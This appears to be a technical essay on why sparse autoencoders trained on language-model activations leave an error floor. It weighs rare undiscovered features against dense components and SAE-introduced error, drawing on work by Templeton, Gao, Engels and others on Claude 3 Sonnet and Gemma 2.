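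Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often the concept occurred. Templeton and colleagues tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar across the categories.

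A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency reached a cut-off slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. Live latents are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving 12 million alive. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

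(The count of live latents is itself a little uncertain for the largest dictionary. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million, so some of the "dead" latents may only be rare.)

Olah extended this reasoning in Anthropic's July 2024 update. A dictionary with 13 million features had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Similarly, Claude knew who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a feature for him. He also suggested that models may have huge numbers of features for memorised passages, each active almost nowhere outside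 its passage.

Templeton and colleagues likewise thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did. On this view, a complete ontology may exist but take too much compute to find.

### Does the model have a feature for every coffee shop?

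The argument depends on inferring what a model's activations contain from the facts the model has learned, and this inference is open to doubt. A model can answer a question about a coffee shop without having a separate direction for that shop. It could combine features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, then retrieve the remaining facts from the weights of a later layer.

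Templeton and colleagues recognise this possibility. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, so a reconstruction can carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. In that case, the missing latent causes no reconstruction error.

The frequency results are also ambiguous. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a rare element might lack a latent because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text, or because Claude never formed a feature for it. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, which favours the first explanation, at least within the range tested. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so if Claude had no features for the rarer concepts, a larger dictionary should not have had latents for them.

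Even so, some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary only divide up a feature that a smaller one already has. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. In the same part of activation space, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Because larger dictionaries both split existing features and add new ones, the number of latents is a poor measure of how many features the model has.

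### How much variance rare features could hold

Olah notes that rare features are individually less important because they are uncommon. But reconstruction error depends on their combined variance, which can be substantial when there are very many of them, even if each contributes only a tiny amount.

A simple model from Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, helps here. Suppose every feature is either on or off, all have the same strength, and their directions are perpendicular. Rank the features from most to least common, and let the frequency of the i-th feature be proportional to i^−(1+a), with a above zero. The best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features. The remaining error is then the total frequency of all the others:

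Σ (i > N) i^−(1+a) ≈ N^(−a)/a

This is a power law in N with no floor. It reproduces the steady fall in error and the order in which Anthropic's dictionaries learned concepts, without noise or curvature.

The same model shows how much depends on the frequencies. Take Olah's minimum estimate literally and suppose the network has 1.3 billion features, of which the SAE has found the 13 million most common. The SAE has then found 1% of the features, but the variance it leaves unexplained could be almost anything:

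| Frequency of the i-th feature | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Proportional to i^−0.74 | 70% |
| Proportional to i^−1 | 21% |
| Proportional to i^−1.26 | 0.9% |

The bottom row uses the feature frequencies that would produce Gao and colleagues' exponent of −0.26 for GPT-2 small. If that pattern continued, a sparse autoencoder could explain almost all the variance while missing 99% of the features.

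The middle row is Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item is a thousand times rarer than the first. Word frequencies roughly follow it, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that the law may be connected to their cut-off rule. Olah's own estimate has the same form, with a hundred times as many features, each about a hundred times rarer, so that together they occur as often as the neighbourhood features they refine. Under Zipf's law, the undiscovered features could therefore account for an error as large as Gao and colleagues' floor.

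The top row comes from Michaud and colleagues, who found that the frequencies of the latents in two SAEs for Gemma 2 fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They read these slopes as values of a between about 0.5 and 0.7. That appears to be a slip, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + a), so a would be negative. Slopes this shallow would put most of the variance in the rarest features. The slopes probably don't stay this shallow among those features, since Anthropic's dictionaries already explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet with 12 million live latents. As Michaud and colleagues warn, the frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features.

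### Can a long tail look like a floor?

A long tail of rare features can be large enough to match the floor, but neither of the simple tails produces the right curve. When a is above zero, the error follows a single power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under Zipf's law with 1.3 billion features, each doubling of the dictionary would remove about three percentage points of variance until the features ran out. In Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for GPT-4, however, each doubling removes less than the one before. A doubling from 131,072 latents removes 2.3 points, and one from a million removes 1.7.

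An error floor appears if a wide gap in frequency separates common features from rare ones. Suppose each token has 20 common features and 5 rare ones drawn uniformly from a pool of 10 billion, and all features are equally strong. The pool supplies 20% of the variance, yet each of its features occurs only once in 2 billion tokens. An SAE with 16 million latents devoted to the pool would cover 0.16% of it, so the error would stay at about 20% for every width that anyone has trained.

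Olah's memorisation features could form such a pool, though he offers them only as a possibility. The concepts that Templeton and colleagues tested show no sign of a gap in frequency, as larger dictionaries covered progressively rarer ones. But cities, animals and elements with one-word names are a narrow sample, and none of them resembles a memorised passage.

Rare features could explain the floor only with an extra assumption about their frequencies, and there is little direct evidence for that assumption. Noise or dense structure explains the bend more simply, and the Gaussian control at least shows that an SAE would learn such a component very slowly. The argument from rare features is stronger as a claim about how many features the model has. Even if the whole floor were noise, Claude 3 Sonnet probably had many features that no SAE had isolated.

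### What later work has added

In 2026, Zaher and colleagues extended the test to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, measuring 844 SAEs that Google had released in 2024. The widest of these have about a million latents, far fewer than the largest SAEs from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results are better evidence of how scaling differs between layers than of what happens at extreme width.

Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. At the same relative depth in the Gemma models, the width exponents were within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.18 at 50 active latents. The agreement is closer than it may appear, because Zaher and colleagues fitted most layers without a floor, which lowers the fitted exponent if a floor exists.

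Zaher and colleagues had to leave the error floor out because most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and many combinations of slope and floor pass through two points. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate a floor. They found floors at those six layers, and the floors were higher where the activations are more curved. But the wider SAEs had also received different amounts of training, and they leave open whether the floors would persist at unlimited width.

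Settling the question by scaling further would take a lot of compute. A dictionary would need about 80 times as many live latents as Anthropic's largest to reach concepts that occur once in a billion tokens. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, compute would rise about 1,500-fold with Gao and colleagues' estimate of the data needed, and about 7,000-fold if the data had to grow in proportion to the latents. Dividing the error into parts takes much less compute. Engels and colleagues found that one part, the error a linear map cannot predict from the activation, stays roughly constant as Gemma's dictionaries widen.

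## Predicting the error from the activation itself

Widening an SAE shows how much of its error a larger dictionary removes, but not what the remaining error consists of. In October 2024, Engels and colleagues tried a test that needs less compute, using linear regression to predict an SAE's error from its input activation. If the SAE has missed whole features, they are still present in the activation, and a linear map should be able to pick out many of them.

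The main result is that a linear map from the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Both figures depend heavily on the SAE, and it is harder than it first appears to infer from this predictability that the SAE is missing features.

### The data

Engels and colleagues used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text dataset. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily than later ones, which could have skewed the results. That left about 247,000 activations per layer. The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. The researchers also tested SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

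They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on the other 97,000. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

Overfitting is not a serious worry here. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a regression with an intercept has 3,585 coefficients for each number it predicts. On 150,000 examples of pure noise, the regression would fit about 2.4% of the variance by chance, and scoring on held-out activations removes even that. But Engels and colleagues split the data randomly by token, which puts neighbouring tokens from the same passage in both the training and test sets. The scores may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be on unfamiliar documents.

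### Predicting the size of the error

Write e(x) for the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The first regression predicts its squared length from the activation:

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

Here a is a direction in activation space and a₀ is a constant. R² was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, and at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it was never below 0.86. Predictions were better for SAEs with more active latents and worse for wider SAEs.

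Engels and colleagues use a simple case to explain how a linear function of the activation x can predict the error's squared length, even though squared length is not a linear function of a vector. Suppose the error consists of missing features that are perpendicular to each other and to everything the SAE has learned, and that each is either absent or present at a fixed strength. If two such features have strengths 2 and 3, let a be 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second. When only the first feature is present, a·x is 2 × 2 = 4, which is the squared length of the error. When both are present, a·x is 4 + 9 = 13, which is again the squared length.

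The prediction becomes imperfect if a feature's strength varies. Engels and colleagues consider strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the true squared length. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because their formula gives 6/√44, or about 0.90. The corrected correlation corresponds to an R² of 0.82, which makes the measured scores easier to explain with missing features than the published 0.73 does.

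To check that the result was not trivial, they tried to predict the error's size from four simpler quantities: the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss. They used Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Beyond the first few layers, all four did much worse than the full activation. In the first few layers, token identity did better, probably because those layers mostly process tokens one at a time. Token identity is the most demanding of these baselines, since each of the others gives the regression a single number, while the full activation gives it 3,584.

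Even so, this regression is weak evidence for missing features. Suppose the error were pure Gaussian noise, twice as large in French text as in English. In 3,584 dimensions, the squared length of Gaussian noise varies by only about 2% between draws, so the direction for French would predict the error's size almost perfectly even though the error contained no features. A high R² shows that some contexts are harder for the SAE than others and that a linear probe can identify them from the activation, but it doesn't show why they are harder.

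### Predicting the error itself

The second regression has to predict every coordinate of the error:

e(x) ≈ Bx + b₀

B is a square matrix with one row per activation dimension, and b₀ is a constant vector. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across the SAEs, and from 0.30 to 0.72 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It fell as SAEs became wider and as they used more active latents. More active latents therefore make the error vector harder to predict, even though they make its size easier to predict.

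This regression divides the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx + b₀

nonlinear error = e(x) − (Bx + b₀)

Least-squares fitting leaves the nonlinear error uncorrelated with every coordinate of the activation, so no other linear map could extract more from it. It also means that the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the whole error. Engels and colleagues express the second part as a share of the activation's variance:

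FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + b₀)

This is the variance that remains unexplained after adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction.

The regression's R² can fall as an SAE gets wider even if the nonlinear error doesn't grow. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and the regression explains half of the error's total variance. The linear and nonlinear errors then each account for 0.10 of the activation's variance. Now suppose a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.15 and the regression explains only a third of its error. Its linear error is 0.05, but its nonlinear error is still 0.10.

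The calculation requires an R² that pools the variance of all coordinates. Engels and colleagues instead average R² over the error vector's coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn that this average need not equal the share of total variance explained. For example, if an error has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance. If the two percentages are swapped, the average is still 0.5, but the regression explains only 18% of the total. Activations often have a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest, so "about half of the error" does not necessarily mean half of the missing variance.

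### What "nonlinear" refers to

The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's own reconstruction that a linear map of x cannot predict, with its sign reversed. This is because e(x) = x − x̂, and a linear map can predict x from x perfectly, so the regression can fail only on x̂. The definition therefore does not imply that this part of the error contains nonlinear features of the network, although the name "nonlinear error" suggests it.

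A linear autoencoder, such as one that kept only the 1,000 directions of greatest variance, would have no nonlinear error. Everything it missed would count as linear error, even if the network stored information along complicated curves in the discarded directions. A perfect SAE would have no nonlinear error either, because its reconstruction would equal the activation x. Nonlinear error appears when a reconstruction is imperfect and depends nonlinearly on x, for instance because a latent switches off abruptly below its threshold.

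Engels and colleagues note that the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction, though they raise this only as a caution about a later experiment. The point matters beyond that experiment because it means the size of the nonlinear error depends on both the SAE and the activations. Curved features in the network can produce this error, and so can encoder mistakes on straight features.

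### Ruling out shrinkage

Uniform shrinkage is one kind of introduced error that a linear map can predict perfectly. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether the regression was only correcting for this shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation and the cosine between them would be close to 1, but they found a cosine of about 0.5.

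A cosine of 0.5 is consistent with missing features. If the SAE omits a part of the activation that is perpendicular to the rest, the cosine between that part and the whole activation is the square root of the part's share of the activation's squared length. The cosine is therefore 0.5 when the missing part accounts for a quarter of the squared length.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this conclusion. It repeated the regressions on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and reports that the Gemma Scope SAEs show almost no shrinkage by a standard measure, meaning that rescaling their reconstructions would hardly bring them closer to the activations. The reconstructions are probably shorter than the activations because they lack something, not because the SAE underestimates everything by the same factor.

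Underestimation that is uneven across features is harder to rule out. Suppose an SAE has learned every feature, but always assigns half the correct strength to a group of weaker features that holds a quarter of the activation's squared length. If that group is perpendicular to the other features, a linear map can predict the error perfectly, and the error has a cosine of 0.5 with the activation. Rescaling the reconstruction would not reveal much, since the best factor would be only 1.08. Engels and colleagues assume that introduced error is not linearly predictable, and the cosine test doesn't establish this for uneven errors. Nothing in the design of JumpReLU SAEs specifically favors this mistake, so it is more a gap in the argument than a likely explanation for the whole linear error.

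### What happens as the dictionary widens

Engels and colleagues found that FVU_nonlinear in the middle layers hardly changed with SAE width when the number of active latents was fixed. It fell when they allowed more active latents. But the linear error shrank as width increased, and this accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the wider SAEs.

Their fits for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B give a sense of the quantities. For SAEs with about 60 active latents and n latents in total, the fitted curve, as Shi and colleagues report it, is

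FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

In the SAE with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal. Half of the fitted FVU at that width is about 15.5% of the variance. Holding the nonlinear part at this value for every width gives the following approximate division:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Nonlinear error | Linear error | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
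| 16,384 | 31% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 50% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 38% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 30% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.5% | 15.5% | 3% | 16% |

On these figures, about five-sixths of the fitted floor would be nonlinear error. If so, most of the error that remains in very wide autoencoders cannot be predicted linearly from the activation, and this part is less likely than the linearly predictable part to consist of undiscovered features.

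Engels and colleagues also infer that some linear error would remain at any width, because the fitted floor lies above the nonlinear part. This conclusion is fragile because the gap is about three percentage points and is the difference between two constants that they extrapolated from the same family of SAEs. If the true curve bends slightly more than a power law allows, the gap could vanish.

The nonlinear part of the error is less constant across layers than the main result suggests. Engels and colleagues also tested layers 5 and 19 in the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 in the larger one. The size of the error and the error vector were about as predictable there as in the middle layers, but FVU_nonlinear fell somewhat as the SAEs widened. They regard this decline as uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at these layers with matching numbers of active latents. Their extrapolation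 to very wide dictionaries relies on the middle layers, where more SAEs are available. If the nonlinear part fell slowly at every layer, it would be weaker evidence against complete feature ontologies than if it never fell.

### The same tokens stay difficult

The third regression compares two SAEs of different widths on the same tokens. For each token, it predicts the length of the larger SAE's error from the length of the smaller one's:

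‖e_large(x)‖ ≈ c·‖e_small(x)‖

The number c is the same for every token. Suppose a small SAE has errors of length 10, 20 and 30 on three tokens, and a larger one has errors of length 8, 16 and 25. Multiplying the small SAE's errors by c = 0.82 gives 8.2, 16.4 and 24.6, which predicts nearly all the variation in the larger SAE's errors.

Engels and colleagues tried this on every pair of layer 20 SAEs with about 60 active latents. The predictions were good for all pairs but worsened as the difference in width grew. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones, so before training a large SAE, researchers can use a much smaller one to identify the tokens the large one would reconstruct badly. The pattern resembles the consistency across layers that Gurnee found in GPT-2 small.

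The division into linear and nonlinear error also holds for individual tokens. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error generally became shorter as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same length. So the constant average at layer 20 does not just come from some tokens improving while others get worse.

Engels and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling the error as a combination of missing features, a dense component, and error introduced by the SAE itself. Once an SAE has 16,000 latents, the dense component and the introduced error already make up much of the total. Neither changes much as the SAE gets wider, so each token keeps most of its error.

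But a simpler explanation, which needs no dense component, is that some tokens may have many more features present than others. An SAE with about 60 active latents would reconstruct those tokens badly at any width, even if its dictionary were complete. The regression also compares only the lengths of the errors, and two SAEs could have equally long errors on a token while missing entirely different things.

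A comparison between different kinds of dictionary helps with both problems. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a replacement for a model's attention layers. An attention layer in Pythia-160M has 12 parallel units, called heads. Lorsa replaces them with about 6,000 much simpler heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and 64 of them are active on each token. Lorsa has to predict the layer's output from its input, while an SAE on the same layer is given that output to reconstruct.

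Despite this difference, the two methods' errors were related. He et al. found that layers where SAEs left more variance unexplained were also harder for Lorsa, both in Pythia-160M and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, the lengths of the two errors were also correlated across tokens, and the errors tended to point in similar directions. Lorsa's errors were generally larger, as expected given its harder task.

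The similarity in direction is the more informative result, because unrelated errors would not usually point the same way in a space of several hundred dimensions. It makes it unlikely that the errors come mainly from quirks of the SAE's encoder, since Lorsa computes its strengths quite differently.

He and colleagues suggest that sparse dictionaries may not match the way the model represents information, or that both methods miss very rare features and dense or nonlinear components. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. Both methods add up a limited number of single directions, so both would drop the weakest features when a token has many active ones. Those dropped features would also produce errors in similar directions.

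### What else would be linearly predictable

Engels and colleagues conclude that the linear error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned. Its predictability and its decline with SAE width both fit this. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on medical text left less of this linear error than general-purpose SAEs did, which is expected if a dictionary can cover more of the features of a narrower subject.

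However, a dense component could be just as predictable. Suppose an activation has 3,000 dimensions that contain sparse features and 584 that contain Gaussian noise. An SAE with 60 active latents would learn the features and leave most of the noise unreconstructed. A linear map could then predict the error almost perfectly by copying the 584 noise dimensions from the activation, even though they contain no features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a dense component in its own perpendicular subspace would belong to the linear error. A high R² therefore shows that the SAE is failing to reconstruct certain directions, but not whether those directions contain discrete features.

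The effect of width is better evidence. In the table above, the linear error falls by nearly 60% when the dictionary becomes 64 times as wide. At the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured for pure noise, the same widening would remove only about 15%. Their control used a different SAE design and activations with 768 dimensions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Most of the linear error in the 16,000-latent SAE seems to be structure that a wider dictionary can capture. This does not show that the structure consists of features, because a wider SAE can also reduce error by learning combinations of known features or by approximating a curve with more directions.

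The linear error that persists in the widest SAEs is harder to interpret, because both a dense component and features too weak to justify a latent would persist. The JumpReLU SAE loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Representing an isolated feature of strength w reduces the squared error by at most w², so leaving it out gives a lower loss whenever w² is below λ. Adding latents doesn't change this unless several weak features occur together often enough to justify a latent for the combination. The omitted features would still be discrete and sparse, and a linear map could find them even though a wider SAE would not.

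In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) generalizes this idea by deriving conditions that any optimal solution of the standard training objective must satisfy, including conditions on what it can leave in the error. An SAE can therefore permanently omit a feature because of its objective, even when training succeeds and there are enough latents.

An SAE gains even less per active latent by representing a feature that occupies several dimensions. A reader commenting on *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggests that the linear error may contain multidimensional subspaces with little variance. An eight-dimensional subspace that holds 1% of the variance could take up eight active latents on a token. In the 16,000-latent SAE, 60 active latents explain about 69% of the variance, or a little over 1% each on average, so latents used for the subspace would each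 explain roughly a tenth as much as the average.

SAEs often learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were training faults. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that they are persistent and often meaningful. Part of the linear error could likewise be information that a sparse dictionary represents badly because the model uses it on most tokens. This would count against a complete ontology in which only a few features are active at once, but it would not make the neglected directions meaningless.

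One experiment moved SAE errors between sentences and so changed which verb form Gemma 2 2B favoured. The same reader proposed repeating it with the linear and nonlinear errors moved separately, which could help to distinguish between these possibilities. If the linear error alone shifted the verb, it could not be just noise in neglected directions, regardless of its dimension or how often it was active.

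## What the nonlinear part of the error consists of

In the 16,000-latent SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about half of the reconstruction error is nonlinear, and this nonlinear error hardly shrinks in wider SAEs. Engels and colleagues conclude that it is mostly introduced error, meaning mistakes about features the SAE has already learned. If they are right, most of the fitted error floor is a flaw in the SAE and implies little about the network.

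The experiments are reasonable evidence that SAEs introduce some error of their own, but weaker evidence of how much, because undiscovered features that overlap with learned ones could leave a nonlinear error of about the same size.

### A model with three kinds of error

Engels and colleagues write the activation as a sum of features plus a dense component:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

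They assume that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, but learns them imperfectly. In place of the true direction yᵢ and strength wᵢ, it uses ŷᵢ and ŵᵢ. Subtracting its reconstruction from the activation leaves three terms:

error = Dense(x) + Σ (i ≤ m) (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σ (i > m) wᵢyᵢ

The sum over learned features (i ≤ m) is the introduced error, and the sum over the rest (i > m) contains the features the SAE has not learned.

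Separate evidence suggests that the dense component belongs to the network. Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents, but a fault in training would probably have produced them again.

An invented example shows why introduced error tends to be nonlinear. Suppose a feature occurs on 3% of tokens, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 equally common. The SAE has the right direction for it, but the latent switches on only above a strength of 1.5. The error is 1 on tokens where the feature's strength is 1, and 0 on all others. The best linear prediction from the feature's strength explains only about 7% of this error's variance, because the error rises and then falls as the strength increases.

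The nonlinear error would equal the introduced error if a linear map could recover all of the dense component and the missing features, but none of the introduced error. When missing features overlap with learned ones, however, the map recovers them only partly, and the nonlinear error includes the rest. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the nonlinear error as an upper bound on the introduced error.

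### The norm test

Engels and colleagues also use the regression on squared length to test whether other vectors are sums of sparse features. For perpendicular features that are either on or off, a short derivation shows why the prediction is exact. Let v be the vector, and suppose feature i has strength wᵢ, which is either 0 or a fixed value sᵢ. Because the directions are perpendicular,

‖v‖² = Σ wᵢ²

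Now take the prediction vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ. Its product with v is

a·v = Σ sᵢwᵢ

The two sums are equal term by term because wᵢ² and sᵢwᵢ both equal 0 when feature i is absent and sᵢ² when it is present. For example, with two features of strengths 3 and 4, both sums equal 25 when both features are present.

The match is only approximate if the directions overlap. If the cosine between these two features is 0.1, the squared length with both present is 27.4, but the prediction that is correct for each feature alone still gives 25. The discrepancy matters little when features overlap slightly and rarely occur together. Engels and colleagues found that SAE latents come close to this case. They fitted a prediction vector to the reconstructions of an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and its dot product with each latent's direction roughly equalled that latent's average strength, as the derivation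 suggests.

Varying feature strengths also weaken the prediction. If the strength w follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴ are 1, 2, 5 and 15. The covariance of w and w² is then 3 and their variances are 1 and 11, so their correlation is 3/√11, or about 0.90. This matches the corrected value, not the published 0.73. For rare features, R² would be 0.94 if strengths were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.75 if they followed an exponential distribution. Real features could therefore have an R² well below 1 on this test even without noise or introduced error.

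Engels and colleagues tested how well the squared lengths of several vectors could be predicted across all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20. The activation's own squared length was almost perfectly predictable, which they call reassuring for the view that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than those of the other vectors, as they expected if the SAEs had introduced part of that error.

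The activation's near-perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because a vector can pass the test without being a sum of many features. If μ is the average activation, then

‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·(x − μ) + ‖x − μ‖²

Only the last term is nonlinear in x. If the average vector is long compared with the spread around it, a linear function of x will predict the squared length well, whatever the spread consists of.

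A single dominant direction can have the same effect. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's middle layer and 70% in Gemma 2 9B's. They trace such directions to massive activations, which are unusually large values concentrated in a few coordinates and tokens. If such a direction is nearly on-or-off, it can pass the norm test almost by itself. This may not apply to Engels and colleagues' data, because they dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage. Leaving out only the first token cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

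Neither problem explains the gap between the linear and nonlinear errors. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so it barely enters the error. But a low score can have causes other than introduced error. Gaussian noise of constant size would score zero, and strongly overlapping features would also score below 1.

### Training new SAEs on each part

If the linear error contains more real features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this on errors from the layer 20 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60. The two parts of its error are about equally large, which makes the comparison fair. They trained a new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens. The FVU was about 0.59 for the SAE trained on the nonlinear error and about 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error.

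Because the linear error may also contain a dense component, which is hard for an SAE to learn, the researchers also compared how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B read the passages that activated a latent most strongly and wrote an explanation of what it responded to. The model used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would fire on other passages. For each SAE, they tested 1,000 random latents, using examples from every level of activation. The latents trained on nonlinear error scored about 5 percentage points lower than those trained on linear error, at both weak and strong activations.

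Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small for two parts that supposedly have different origins. The nonlinear error also has a lot of structure, since the new SAE explained about 41% of its variance. By a rough calculation, an SAE with 16,000 latents and 60 active would explain only about 15% of Gaussian noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions. (Real errors are easier to fit than this noise because their variance is uneven.)

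Introduced error can also be sparse and meaningful, so this structure is not evidence against it. In the threshold example, the error lies along the true feature's direction and appears only on tokens where that feature is weakly present. A second SAE could learn this direction, and its latent would be about as interpretable as weak occurrences of the feature generally are. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish features the SAE never learned from features it learned but sometimes drops.

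The same problem affects a test on the model's output. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the loss added by using the reconstruction alone went away. Each part removed roughly the share that its size would suggest, with the linear error perhaps removing slightly more. The nonlinear error clearly affects later layers, but adding it back would reduce the loss even if it consisted entirely of SAE mistakes, because that would undo the mistakes.

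Error introduced by the SAE can carry specific information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that copying error terms between sentences changed which verb form Gemma 2 2B favoured. In a discussion of that work, one reader suggested that if the nonlinear part was responsible, the error might matter only because it keeps the activation in a state typical for the model. The reader agreed that the change in verb form made this explanation much weaker. However, the verb form could change even if the SAE had learned a "plural subject" feature. An SAE that drops weak occurrences of that feature would leave an error that contains information about whether the subject is plural.

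Engels and colleagues also used the nonlinear error to predict which tokens larger SAEs would reconstruct badly. They reasoned that introduced error persists as dictionaries widen, so its size in a small SAE should help predict the total error in a large one. Adding the size of the nonlinear error to the regression reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. This is weak evidence that the nonlinear error includes introduced error, because the size of the nonlinear error on each token stays about the same when the dictionary widens, and any error with that property would help the prediction, whatever it consists of.

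### Calibration on artificial data

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2, so Engels and colleagues checked their method on data for which they controlled the answer. They took reconstructions from a layer 20 SAE with 16,000 latents and treated them as if they were activations. These artificial activations are sparse sums of known directions. The researchers then produced each kind of error deliberately:

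- They switched off some of the SAE's latents to imitate missing features.
- They added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations to imitate a dense component.
- They added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error.

They estimated introduced error from the nonlinear part. For the dense component, they used the gap between that part and the level at which the total error flattened out. Both estimates closely tracked the noise that they were supposed to measure:

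| Added noise | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise in the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The 0.14 suggests that a little of the dense component can end up in the nonlinear error. A larger limitation is that the simulation used random noise for the introduced error, and no linear map can predict random noise. The calibration shows that regression separates this kind of noise from the rest of the error, but not that real SAE mistakes behave like it. The artificial activations also contain only directions that an SAE had found, so they cannot show how real undiscovered features overlap with learned ones.

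The method failed on a different kind of artificial data. Engels and colleagues summed random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, drawing about 100 at a time from a pool of 100,000 whose frequencies followed a power law. They then masked some of the vectors to imitate an SAE that had not learned them. They added no noise or other error, so the method should have measured no nonlinear error. But as they masked more vectors, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together followed a parabola, which was lowest when about half of the vectors were masked.

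The parabola has a simple explanation. Suppose that missing features hold a fraction q of the variance, and that both the missing and the learned features are spread evenly over all dimensions. Every direction in the activation then contains the same mixture of the two. The best linear guess at the missing part is qx, and the variance it fails to explain is

(1 − q)²q + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q)

This quantity is zero when no features are missing. It is also zero when all features are missing, because the error is then the activation itself. It peaks at 25% of the variance when q is one half. All of it counts as nonlinear error, although it results entirely from undiscovered features.

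Applying this formula to the fitted total errors for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B gives figures close to the measured nonlinear error, which the last column holds constant, as Engels and colleagues do:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Nonlinear error if only overlapping features are missing | Nonlinear error estimated for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 21% | 15.5% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 19% | 15.5% |
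| 1,048,576 | 22% | 17% | 15.5% |

Complete overlap is too pessimistic an assumption for Gemma. Under it, a linear map would recover only 31% of the 16,000-latent SAE's error, but a linear map recovers about half. Partial overlap could still account for much of the nonlinear error, so the size of that error is not enough to establish that the SAE introduced it.

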